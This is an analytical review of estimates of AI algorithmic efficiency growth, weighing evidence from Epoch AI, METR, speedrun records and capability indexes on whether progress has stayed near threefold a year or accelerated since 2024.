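If the rate changed around 2017, the Transformer is the obvious candidate for the cause. Ho and colleagues estimated its compute-equivalent gain at between 3 and 46. They considered whether it had been a pivotal innovation followed by less important advances, because algorithms had been contributing less to performance relative to compute. They estimated each contribution using Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages a factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. Algorithms accounted for about 41% of the improvement between a 2012 network and a 2016 one, but only 13% of the improvement between a 2018 Transformer and Gopher, a large model from 2021.

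Ho and colleagues thought the more likely reason was that algorithms had kept improving at the same pace while compute grew faster, particularly around 2018 and 2019. Another possible reason is that algorithmic progress had slowed, either gradually or because the biggest idea had already arrived. To test this, they compared efficiency growth before and after a 2018 cutoff. Growth should have slowed from 2018 on if the Transformer had used up much of the available progress, but it was slightly faster.

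One difficulty with this argument is that the earliest Transformer in their data with the design that later became standard for language models also dates from 2018, so a cutoff at the start of that year puts its arrival in the later period. The cutoffs at 2019 and 2020 are a better test of progress after that arrival, and neither showed a slowdown. The evidence against a slowdown is therefore fairly good, and better than the evidence against a moderate speed-up.

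*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists two estimates from 2025, about fourfold and threefold a year. Both are close to the 2024 estimate, as one would expect if the rate had barely changed. But the first is a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the second comes from the prices of open models, so neither measures the same thing as a fit to text loss.

### More research, harder ideas

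A constant rate may seem strange in a field that was growing so quickly. Private investment in AI start-ups rose from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018, according to figures that Hernandez and Brown collected. Money raised through public offerings, mergers and acquisitions rose from $5 billion to $23 billion. If more research always meant proportionally faster progress, the doubling time should have become much shorter.

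The usual explanation is that each gain takes more research than the last. Hernandez and Brown cite the economist Nicholas Bloom and co-authors, who found that doubling the density of computer chips every two years came to require over 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Hernandez and Brown thought growth in AI investment had probably been important for keeping algorithmic progress at the rate they measured.

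In the law of research growth that Erdil and colleagues use, efficiency $E$ and research input $I$ determine the growth rate of efficiency:

$$g_E = \theta E^{-\beta} I^{\lambda}$$

where $\beta$ sets how quickly ideas become harder to find and $\lambda$ sets how much extra research helps at any one time. As efficiency rises, the first factor pulls the growth rate down. More research pushes it back up. The two effects cancel when

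$$g_E = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\, g_I$$

where $g_I$ is the growth rate of research input. The ratio $\lambda/\beta$ is called the returns to research. It is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research input, once the two are in balance.

The balance also restores itself. Taking the logarithm of the first equation and differentiating gives

$$\frac{d \ln g_E}{dt} = \lambda g_I - \beta g_E$$

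If efficiency grows faster than the balanced rate, the right-hand side is negative and growth slows; if it grows more slowly, growth picks up. Progress therefore settles at a constant rate as long as research input keeps growing by the same percentage each year. This is probably the best theoretical argument for expecting a steady rate, since it explains why neither a burst of good ideas nor a shortage of them would change the rate permanently.

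How quickly the balance returns depends on the field. For computer vision, Erdil and colleagues used a doubling time of nine months for efficiency and measured research input by the number of authors publishing on the subject, which their figures imply doubled about every 13 months. They estimated returns of 1.44, with a 90% range from 0.82 to 2.42. At their central values for $\lambda$ and $\beta$, a small departure from the balanced rate would halve in about nine months.

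The chess program Stockfish, by contrast, does not seem to have been in balance at all. Erdil and colleagues measured research input by the number of tests of code changes that developers ran each day. That number grew 23% a year, while Stockfish's efficiency grew 55% a year. They estimated returns of 0.83, and returns below 1 imply that in balance efficiency should grow more slowly than research input. At their values, a departure from the balanced rate would take about eight years to shrink by half. Chess was the software field with the best data, so a steady balance can't be taken for granted elsewhere.

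The figures for computer vision are also circular, because Erdil and Besiroglu assumed a constant rate when they estimated the nine-month doubling time. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* makes a similar criticism of work on research returns more generally, which relies on average growth rates and on assumptions such as constant software progress. Estimates made this way can't show that the rate was steady, even though the theory can explain why it would be.

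A field that grows smoothly is a poor place to test the theory. If research input and efficiency both grow exponentially, researchers can estimate the ratio $\lambda/\beta$ from the data, but not the two numbers separately. Erdil and colleagues had this problem with productivity in the United States from 1948 to 2014. The number of researchers and the level of productivity rose so closely together that 67 yearly observations were only about as useful as three for telling $\lambda$ and $\beta$ apart. They could not rule out that the number of researchers had no effect. With Stockfish, they could rule out that research input had no effect, but they could not correct for the possibility that developers ran more tests when progress looked promising.

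Counts of researchers also leave out the compute used for experiments, which Erdil and colleagues mention as an input they might have missed. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* observes that hardware and software have historically improved at similarly rapid rates. One explanation is that better hardware lets researchers try more complex ideas, some of which improve efficiency. If so, steady growth in computing power may have helped keep algorithmic progress steady.

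*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives rough yearly growth rates at an AI lab of 1.3 for compute, 0.85 for labour and 1.1 for efficiency. Read as continuous rates, these mean that compute grows by a factor of about 3.7 a year, labour by 2.3 and efficiency by 3. If compute gets about two-thirds of the weight and labour the rest, as in the paper's calculation, the combined research input grows at about 1.15 a year, close to the 1.1 for efficiency. This is consistent with each doubling of research input producing about one doubling of efficiency.

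### Why the balance need not last

A steady rate of progress depends on steady growth in research input, but budgets and hiring can change abruptly. With the equations' central values for computer vision, the rate of progress would fall by half in about 13 months if research input stopped growing. If research input began to double twice as often, the doubling time of efficiency would eventually drop from 9 months to 4½. In its summary of the language-model work, Epoch AI called it unclear whether the rate would continue. It thought the answer would depend on how fast investment grew and how far AI could take over the work of human researchers.

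The second of these, full automation of research, could upset the balance more thoroughly, because it would remove the mechanism that makes a steady rate likely. When people do the research, the amount of research doesn't depend directly on how efficient the algorithms are. If AI systems did all of it on a fixed stock of hardware, more efficient algorithms would increase the amount of research. The rate of progress would then rise if returns were above 1, fall if they were below 1, and stay constant only if they were exactly 1, a case that Epoch AI calls knife-edged and sets aside.

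Existing estimates don't establish whether the rate would rise or fall. The central estimate is 0.83 for chess and above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software, but none of these differs from 1 by a statistically significant amount. Epoch AI gives more weight to chess because the data are better. It also cautions that the vision estimate concerns the efficiency of training, while the feedback depends on how efficiently a finished model can do research.

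Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* weighs this feedback against diminishing returns. The need for experiments may determine which is stronger. If researchers need compute to test their ideas, adding AI researchers without adding hardware helps less than their number would suggest. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* estimates that this cuts the effective returns to about a third, which puts them below 1. Progress under automation would then slow down unless the supply of compute kept growing.

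AI appears to have begun adding to the work of human developers. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* includes a study of the code behind Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The share of working days on which a contributor completed a very large piece of work rose from about 2% in the second quarter of 2025 to about 8% a year later. This measures programming on a single project, and more code doesn't necessarily mean more efficient training. But it suggests that research input may now grow faster than labs can hire people and buy hardware.

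People did nearly all of the research behind the models of 2012 to 2023, so this objection doesn't affect the historical estimate, only attempts to extend the trend to later models. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* estimates gains of 16 to 60 times a year for 2023 to 2025, compared with about 3 times a year in the earlier period, though it also counts improvements from post-training.

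## Newer efficiency estimates and whether they show a faster rate

One argument for acceleration comes from comparing estimates from different periods. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach a given loss fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. Most estimates based on newer models are higher, and the highest is about 60-fold a year. If all of them measured the same quantity, progress would have sped up enormously.

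In a 2025 passage quoted in Steven Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Dario Amodei cited a rate of 1.68 times a year from a paper his team published in 2020. He thought the rate had probably risen a lot since, and guessed that it was now about 4 times a year. The 2020 figure evidently comes from Hernandez and Brown, since their doubling time of 16 months is equivalent to 1.68 times a year. Their figure is for image classifiers that match AlexNet, while Amodei's guess is for large language models, so the two rates differ in task as well as date.

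### Sixfold a year from capability scores

Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated the rate from the capability scores they had built out of many benchmarks. They assumed that a model's capability $C_m$ depends on its training compute $F_m$ as follows:

$$C_m = k \log F_m + b$$

Here $k$ is how much capability extra compute adds, and $b$ is the quality of the model's algorithms and data. If $b$ rises by $\Delta b$ in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of $e^{\Delta b/k}$.

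The paper estimated $k$ from three families of four Llama models each, with an average of 0.168. It then calculated $b$ for the other models with known training compute, excluding distilled ones. Among models at the frontier of capability, $b$ rose by 0.297 a year, which implies that efficiency grew by a factor of $e^{0.297/0.168}$, or about 6, each year. That estimate ranges from 1 to 50 depending on which Llama family is used to estimate $k$.

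Most of this uncertainty comes from the Llama 3.1 family, whose $k$ is only 0.12, compared with 0.18 and 0.20 for the two older families. A low $k$ raises the estimate because it attributes less of the growth in capability to compute, which leaves more for algorithms, and because it makes each unit of capability equivalent to more compute. With $k$ from Llama 3.1 alone, the rate is 20-fold a year, and with $k$ from Llama 2 it is fourfold. Ho, Denain and colleagues could not explain the low value and trusted it less, but had no strong reason to leave it out.

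They also tried several other methods:

| Method | Yearly factor | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Main method, most capable models | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| Main method, most efficient models | 9 | 3 to 40 |
| Main method, distilled models included | 5 | 2 to 40 |
| $k$ estimated from all models at once, most capable models | 2.7 | 1.1 to 6.5 |
| One regression on compute and release date | 20 | 7 to 40 |
| Direct comparison of models with similar scores | 10 | 2 to 400 |

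The estimate of 2.7 is probably too low. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, so estimating $k$ from all models at once counts some of the gains from better algorithms as gains from compute. The regression on compute and date also has trouble separating the two, yet it gives 20. On the same data, the choice of method therefore changes the estimate more than sevenfold, far more than the twofold difference between 3 and 6 that is supposed to show acceleration.

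The older estimate is no more precise, and its widest interval covers every central figure in the table. Some newer work also finds no increase. Epoch AI lists a 2025 estimate by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker of threefold a year (interval 2 to 40), the same rate as the older estimate.

### The estimate of 16 to 60 times a year

Aaron Scher's estimate in *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* (December 2025) is much further from the old one. Scher took training compute from Epoch AI's database and capability from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each of several index scores (5, 10, 15 and so on), he selected the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model had needed. He then fitted a line to the logarithm of their compute against release date, and the slope gives the yearly saving in compute at that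 level of capability.

The models date from March 2023 to September 2025. The median slope is 1.21 orders of magnitude a year, or 16-fold. Scher also weighted the lines subjectively, giving more weight to those based on more models. The weighted mean is 1.76 orders of magnitude a year, or nearly 60-fold.

Each line is based on between two and eight models, and the slopes range from about twofold to 30,000-fold a year. The steepest line is for a score of 45 and covers only February to September 2025. Removing it, with Scher's other weights unchanged, lowers the weighted mean from 57-fold to about 25-fold. The median of 16-fold hardly changes, so it is the safer of the two headline figures.

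A critic of the estimate objected that two models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, drove the result. Many people believe that their developers used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms. If such a model is the first to reach some score, the trend line for that score starts at too much compute, and later models of ordinary efficiency look like a breakthrough. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out about a week after Grok 3 and reached the same band of scores with far less compute by Epoch AI's estimate, but a week of algorithmic progress would not explain a tenfold saving.

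Scher reran the analysis without the two models. The weighted mean fell from 57-fold to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The critic accepted that the objection was wrong as stated, but still considered the method unreliable because the slopes differ so much. Both agreed that threefold was too low for what Scher was measuring.

The same problem appears at the bottom of the scale. GPT-4, with an index score of 21.5, is the first model in the data to pass 5, 10, 15 and 20, because earlier and weaker models lack either a score or a compute estimate. The line for a score of 5 therefore starts with a model much larger than that score required, which exaggerates the later saving.

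Scher calls the measured quantity "catch-up", which is how fast the compute needed for a capability falls after a model first reaches it. Scher distinguishes this from frontier progress, which is the extent to which better algorithms would improve the leading models at a given amount of compute. Catch-up could be faster than frontier progress because followers can train on a leading model's outputs and already know that the capability is achievable. Catch-up could also speed up if copying became easier, even if leading developers weren't finding new methods any faster.

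Another difficulty is that a newer model may need less training compute but more inference compute, as in the one pair of models Scher checked. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a reasoning model, outperformed Qwen2.5-72B with roughly a tenth of the training compute. It came out about seven and a half months later, so the training compute needed fell at a rate of about 40-fold a year. But the newer model generates so many more tokens per answer that it costs more to run, despite being smaller.

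### Speedrun records

The NanoGPT speedrun avoids some of these problems because its target is fixed. *Modded-NanoGPT*, the contest's public code repository, lists the records (Jordan, Bernstein and colleagues, 2024). The May 2024 baseline took 45 minutes and 10 billion tokens to train. By October 2025 the record was 2 minutes 21 seconds, with 0.73 billion tokens. It was about 86 seconds in March 2026 (METR, 2026), and in June Wang (2026) reported that the AI company Recursive had lowered the record from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds.

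On a logarithmic plot against date, the record does not fall in a straight line. Its slope changes several times:

| Period | Record in minutes | Halvings a year |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 to January 2025 | 45 to 2.93 | 5.9 |
| February to July 2025 | 3.00 to 2.82 | 0.2 |
| July to October 2025 | 2.82 to 2.35 | 1.0 |
| October 2025 to March 2026 | 2.35 to 1.43 | about 1.8 |
| March to June 2026 | 1.43 to 1.29 | about 0.6 |

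The second row starts slightly above the end of the first because the organisers changed the timing rules and timed the same program again.

The clearest change is a slowdown in early 2025. Progress was faster before then mostly because contestants were catching up with existing research. METR classified the 77 records up to March 2026 by where their ideas came from. It found that the first 20 mainly imported techniques already known from research, and that only one was an invention: Muon, an optimizer (a rule for adjusting a model's parameters during training). About a third of the later records were inventions. Over the whole contest, imported ideas made training 6.7 times faster, adapted ideas 3.0 times and invented ones 1.6 times.

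After January 2025, the record time halved about 0.9 times a year on average, a 1.9-fold annual improvement. Progress sped up from the middle of 2025. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes the changes behind the first part of this recovery, many of which had not appeared outside the contest. But contestants were also submitting more, setting about 20 records in the nine months to October 2025 and another 36 in the next five, so some of the faster progress probably reflects more people trying. By the spring of 2026 the pace had dropped again. A contest with one small model can't show how fast large laboratories were progressing, but after the first eight months of catching up, its gains were nowhere near 16-fold a year.

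The cost of matching GPT-2, a 2019 language model, provides a longer series. Willison (2026) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who put the original training cost at about $43,000 and can now train a slightly better model for about $73. The cost fell about 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year, partly because hardware became cheaper. Byrnes suggests that hardware contributed roughly a factor of 6, better data 8, learning algorithms 5, and code better fitted to the processors 2.5. Excluding hardware, the cost fell about 100-fold, or about 1.9-fold a year.

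The factor of 2.5 is hard to check. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a reply to Byrnes, compares how much of their processors' theoretical speed large training runs achieved. The share was 30% in 2019 and between 38% and 55% in later runs, less than a twofold increase. More efficient use of processors may therefore have contributed little to large runs beyond keeping up with their growing size. Karpathy's series compares only two dates, so it gives an average rate and can't show whether that rate changed.

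### The price of a given score

The price of using a model has fallen faster than the cost of training one. Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score fell 9-fold, 40-fold or 900-fold a year, depending on the score. These are prices per token and don't reflect how many tokens a model needs for an answer, so a reasoning model with a low price per token can still be expensive to use.

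*The Price of Progress* (2025), another paper by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, instead measures the cost of running a whole benchmark. By this measure, the price of a given level of performance fell 5- to 10-fold a year. The drop reflects cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins as well as better algorithms. To remove the effect of margins, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open models, which any company can host, so competition keeps prices close to costs. They then divided by the fall in hardware prices, which left an estimate for algorithmic progress of about threefold a year.

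This number matches the older estimate for training, but Byrnes points out that it measures the compute needed to run a model. He attributes most of the fall to distillation. As the largest models improve, so do the small ones distilled from them, which soon reach scores that once required a large model. Training compute need not fall at the same rate, particularly if the total includes the compute used to train the large teacher model.

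Prices also seem to fall faster at higher levels of performance. Models have reached those levels only recently, so the average rate of decline will be higher for the newest scores than for older ones, even if the rate at each level is constant.

### What reasoning training added

Reasoning models are the best candidate for a real rise in the rate, because they introduced a source of improvement that is missing from the 2012 to 2023 data. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), by Anson Ho and Arden Berg, estimates the compute-equivalent gain from this source. Ho and Berg fitted an S-shaped curve to the benchmark scores and pre-training compute of OpenAI's GPT models, then used it to estimate how much pre-training compute an ordinary GPT model would need to match o1, the first reasoning model. On a set of hard science questions, the answer was about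 9 times the compute of GPT-4o, o1's likely starting point, which is a compute-equivalent gain of about 9.

Across three science and mathematics benchmarks and several pairs of models, the efficiency gains from reasoning range from 1x to 100x, with a central estimate of about 10x. The reasoning models probably used less than 20% more training compute than the models they were built from. Ho and Berg think reasoning may have brought a larger gain than the Transformer on these benchmarks. The gain is much smaller elsewhere. Reasoning made almost no difference on about a tenth of the benchmarks they checked, and helped little with creative writing or guessing where a photograph was taken.

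About half of the gain comes from longer answers rather than training. Ho and Berg separated the two effects using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can run with or without extended thinking. With thinking on, it wrote 10 to 20 times as many tokens. If training and thinking contribute equally to a tenfold gain, each accounts for a factor of about 3.2.

A single gain of this size can raise a short-run average a lot. Suppose reasoning multiplied efficiency by 10 once, while all other progress continued at threefold a year. Over two years, efficiency would rise 3 × 3 × 10 = 90-fold, or about 9.5-fold a year. Counting only the part due to training gives 5.4-fold a year. These figures are close to the estimates of 6 and 9 by Ho, Denain and colleagues, even though the underlying rate in this example never changes. A lasting acceleration would require continued gains of similar size. Ho and Berg expected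 high returns from reasoning for at least another year, because the method was new and developers had only begun to scale it up.

### Better data in pre-training

The newer estimates may also be too high because they measure benchmark scores, which depend heavily on the choice of training text. Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han tested this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They took one public training recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on combinations of recipe and text. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The text ranged from OpenWebText, a set of pages linked on Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, which a trained classifier had filtered for usefulness. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

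At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newer text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, or 1.51-fold a year, and the newer recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7, or 1.24-fold a year. Moving from the 2019 pair to the 2025 pair reduced it about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year. This is only a third of the 44-fold reduction expected if the two factors multiplied, so their effects on compute overlap, even though Patel and Han found that their effects on the benchmark score were mostly independent.

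The experiment is useful here because it applies a single method to years on both sides of 2023, but the results for individual years are too noisy to show whether the rate of progress changed. For example, the Pile, a large and varied text collection, did worse than OpenWebText, probably because much of it was scientific and legal text that didn't help on these benchmarks. At the largest scale, one newer recipe also did worse than GPT-2's.

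Patel and Han give several reasons why their rate is so far below threefold. Some methods help only in larger models or with longer texts, and their tests left out tokenizers and synthetic data (text written by other models). The balance between data and recipes could also change with scale. A small model has little capacity to waste on poor text, whereas a large one may gain more from a bigger collection than from a cleaner one.

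In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge also argued that data was the main source of progress, but he saw signs that algorithms themselves had begun to contribute more. His examples were reinforcement learning finally working, larger design changes at DeepSeek and Google, and the spread of the Muon optimizer. These would be consistent with acceleration, though Millidge thought that even reinforcement learning succeeded partly because better data had made models good enough to earn some reward from the start.

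### Comparing both periods by one method

A fair test of whether progress has sped up needs the same measure before and after 2023. The closest published comparison is Gundlach's *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (2026), which estimates that the speedrun's methods improved efficiency 1.61-fold a year relative to GPT-2 from 2019 to 2026. Earlier experiments by Gundlach and his colleagues found a total gain of 155-fold between 2012 and 2023 for models of about 10¹⁸ FLOP, or 1.58-fold a year. Taken at face value, these estimates show no change in the rate at small scale.

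The match is weaker than it looks, because the older figure includes the switch to the Transformer, while the speedrun starts from a Transformer. The two methods also give different savings for 2019 to 2023, the years they share. The experiments imply a 2.85-fold saving, and the speedrun rate implies 6.8-fold. If the experiments are accurate for those four years and the speedrun is accurate for all seven, a saving of nearly tenfold remains for 2023 to 2026. Progress would then have accelerated to about 2.1-fold a year, from 1.3-fold a year in 2019 to 2023.

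We can't tell from the speedrun which of these readings is right, because its records show when someone first used an idea in the contest, not when researchers discovered it. Gundlach spread the total evenly over seven years. The experiments tested only a handful of innovations and, as he acknowledges, probably missed some, which would make progress in the earlier years look slower than it was.

At larger scale, Epoch AI compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released about five years later. Both took about the same training compute, but the newer model does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI infers progress of 2- to 5-fold a year from the relation between compute and MMLU scores in other GPT models, or between about 30-fold and 3,000-fold over five years.

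This puts some limit on how much the rate can have risen. Three years of threefold yearly gains followed by two years of sixfold gains would give about 970-fold, well inside the range. If the gains in the last two years were 16-fold instead, the total would be about 6,900-fold, and at 60-fold it would be about 97,000-fold. The comparison is therefore consistent with a doubling of the yearly factor, but hard to reconcile with Scher's figures as a measure of general progress. However, it covers only one pair of models on one benchmark, and gpt-oss-20b may not have been the most efficient model of its time.

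Post-training remains the main obstacle to a like-for-like comparison. The estimate of threefold a year for 2012 to 2023 leaves it out, although it had already produced some gains by then. Davidson and colleagues found that individual additions made after initial training usually improved performance on the tasks they helped with as much as 5 to 30 times the training compute would have. Including these gains would raise the older rate too, by an unknown amount. Epoch AI's best guess for the current rate, counting all training compute, is 10-fold a year, with an 80% range from 2 to 50. It doubts that this rate held for the whole period since GPT-2, because six years of it would make DeepSeek-V3 a million times as efficient as GPT-2, and the two designs aren't that different. Epoch AI considers a recent speed-up possible, but it does not know how fast total efficiency was growing before post-training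 became so important.

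## The case that progress sped up in 2024 and again in late 2025

The second main argument for acceleration is that scores on capability indexes began to rise faster in 2024, and those of one developer, Anthropic, rose faster again from late 2025. The data include reasoning models and run to October 2026, unlike the data behind the steady-rate view. But the indexes measure capability, and drawing a conclusion about algorithms from them takes several more steps.

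### The bend in the Epoch Capabilities Index

The best ECI score grew by 8.3 points a year before 8 April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year after it, according to a line with one bend that Epoch AI fitted to the data. Epoch AI started with 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025 and kept the 17 that set a record when they came out. It tried 5,000 possible dates for the bend and chose the one that fitted best. After a penalty for the extra parameters, the evidence favoured the bent line over a straight one by a factor of 5.7 or 13.5, depending on the penalty. The bent line also did better in 80% to 90% of random resamples of the data.

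The 90% interval for the speed-up runs from 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the interval for its date from March 2023 to August 2024. So the data support a speed-up fairly well but leave its size and timing open. The scores of a few record holders give a better idea of where the bend comes from:

| Record holder | Release | ECI | Points a year since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 118.6 | |
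| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 7.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 127.3 | 1.4 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 21.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154.0 | 12.7 |

The best score barely moved for 13 months after GPT-4, then rose 15 points in eight months. Growth in 2025 was faster than before GPT-4 but much slower than in those eight months. Part of the apparent speed-up in 2024 therefore comes from the stall just before it. That stall may not be real, since GPT-4's score has an interval from 115 to 133 and a later version of the model scored only 121.9. If the lower score is used, growth was slow both before GPT-4 and in the 13 months after it, and the 2024 speed-up remains.

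The early slope also depends on a few models from the winter of 2021–22 whose scores are very uncertain. DeepMind's Gopher, for example, scores 104, with an interval from 82 to 110. If the true scores of such models were below their central estimates, early growth was faster and the later speed-up smaller. Epoch AI reports that leaving out all models from before 2023 does not substantially change its conclusions.

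### Longer tasks

METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks that models can complete, also began to grow faster. METR originally estimated that it doubled every seven months, which is slightly more than tripling each year. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the revised estimates of January 2026, estimated that it grew about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year recently, so the slope on a logarithmic scale roughly doubled.

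Epoch AI fitted two connected lines to METR's earlier estimates and found a smaller change, a 40% increase in slope in October 2024. Results for individual models suggest a similar date. The horizon rose from about 5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 30 minutes for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, doubling every eight months. It then reached 2 hours 17 minutes with GPT-5 in August 2025, doubling about every four months.

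Later estimates are higher but much less precise. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours in February 2026, twice the figure for GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. But METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, already ranged from under 2 hours to over 20, so a doubling between estimates this uncertain could easily be noise.

The speed-up may also be temporary. *METR Time Horizons* predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute spending. A developer can quickly multiply a small share without spending much more in total, but once the share is large, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the whole budget.

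METR revised its measurements again in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new version has much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but that models did worse on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

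Data from inside AI companies raise a similar doubt about how far the trend extends. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam compares benchmark projections with success rates on real research work. Naam estimates that models complete tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google with 80% reliability. Projections from capability scores gave tasks 33 to 41 times as long. A constant gap wouldn't affect the growth rate, but Naam found that from June to October 2026 the task length at OpenAI grew much more slowly than the projections did.

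### Four measures and eight curves

Epoch AI's most thorough test, published in April 2026, asked which shape of curve best predicts later models. Epoch AI used four measures of capability:

- the ECI, extended back to March 2022 with a score for GPT-3.5;
- the logarithm of METR's time horizon;
- an index built from answers to individual mathematics questions, from school competition level to research level;
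- an index built from WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems that models solve by writing code.

It fitted eight curves to each, where $y$ is the score and $t$ is time:

| Curve | Formula | Growth in the score |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | $y = a + bt$ | Constant |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models | Two constant rates, with a possible jump between the lines |
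| Piecewise line | One line, or two joined at a break | Constant, or constant with one change |
| Log-augmented line | $y = a + t(b + c\ln t)$ | Rises slowly |
| Quadratic | $y = a + bt + ct^2$ | Rises by the same amount every year |
| Power law | $y = a + b(t+t_0)^p$ | Rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | $y = a + be^{ct}$ | Rises by the same percentage every year |
| Hyperbola | $y = a + b/(t_0 - t)$ | Rises without limit as $t$ approaches $t_0$ |

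Epoch AI fitted each curve to data up to a cut-off date, scored its predictions of later models, and repeated this with later cut-offs, a method called expanding-window cross-validation. A flexible curve can fit past data closely and still score badly on this test. The first cut-offs were January 2024 for the time horizon, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML. Epoch AI chose in advance to judge the curves mainly by their prediction errors over six months.

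More frequent releases can make progress look faster than it is, so Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways: record-setting models only, the main numbered releases of three developers, and the best score available on each day, with and without smoothing between records. It also left out single models or blocks of days to see whether the ranking of the curves changed. The main conclusions held in all four versions.

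Separate trends for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best overall predictions for the ECI, time horizons and mathematics. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the test is stronger evidence for acceleration than for this particular form of it.

"Reasoning" also covers several changes. Over the same few months, developers trained models to write out their working, used more reinforcement learning and let models use more inference compute. The test can't separate the effects of these changes, which matters because a better training method is algorithmic progress, while a longer answer from the same model mostly isn't.

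WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted its data best. The benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers have not focused on this setting in reinforcement learning, so the speed-up may be confined to the skills they did train. Alternatively, the data may be too thin to show an acceleration, since they include only about a year of models from before the reasoning era.

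Epoch AI cautions that the three accelerating measures mostly test programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in these fields automatically, which makes the fields well suited to reinforcement learning, and developers deliberately targeted them. The three measures also cover many of the same models and similar skills, so their results are not fully independent. The study is good evidence that progress on automatically checkable tasks sped up around 2024, but much weaker evidence that AI progress sped up in general.

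### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The evidence for a second speed-up, in late 2025, comes mainly from one developer, Anthropic. From August to October 2026, METR staff examined internal data at the company and interviewed about 15 employees for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic provided scores for unreleased models, along with data on training compute and on efficiency in both pre-training and reinforcement learning.

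The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI, on which scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). After weighing all the evidence, most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 would not surprise them.

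The wider range is a better guide than the confidence interval. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed gave speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these fitted the data about equally well.

The case for a lasting speedup depends heavily on internal models that outsiders can't test. METR's data included three such models, whose training ended between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the public models alone could also be explained by a single jump in scores with Claude Mythos, with the slope otherwise unchanged. The internal models also sit above the old trend, which makes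 a lasting change more likely than a single jump.

METR also gives reasons why its estimate could be wrong in either direction. The true speed-up could be larger because:

- some growth rates had recently risen further;
- AI was taking over more research tasks;
- the index had sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

It could be smaller, or AI's part in it could be, because:

- factors other than AI contributed to Anthropic's research;
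- the index concentrates on tasks with checkable answers;
- Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look fast by comparison.

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR acknowledges that readers must rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that revealing the causes of the speed-up would be commercially harmful and would help other developers go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

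### Anthropic's own figures

Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview gave slope ratios from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on the break date. The system card (the technical report that accompanies a model) for Claude Opus 4.7 included a second reading of Mythos. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasts, calculated from it that Mythos represented about six months of progress in 2.2 months. Outside analysts had placed Mythos on trend, but a reader objected that both conclusions relied on the same data points from Anthropic. If so, the analysts disagreed about the earlier trend, not about Mythos.

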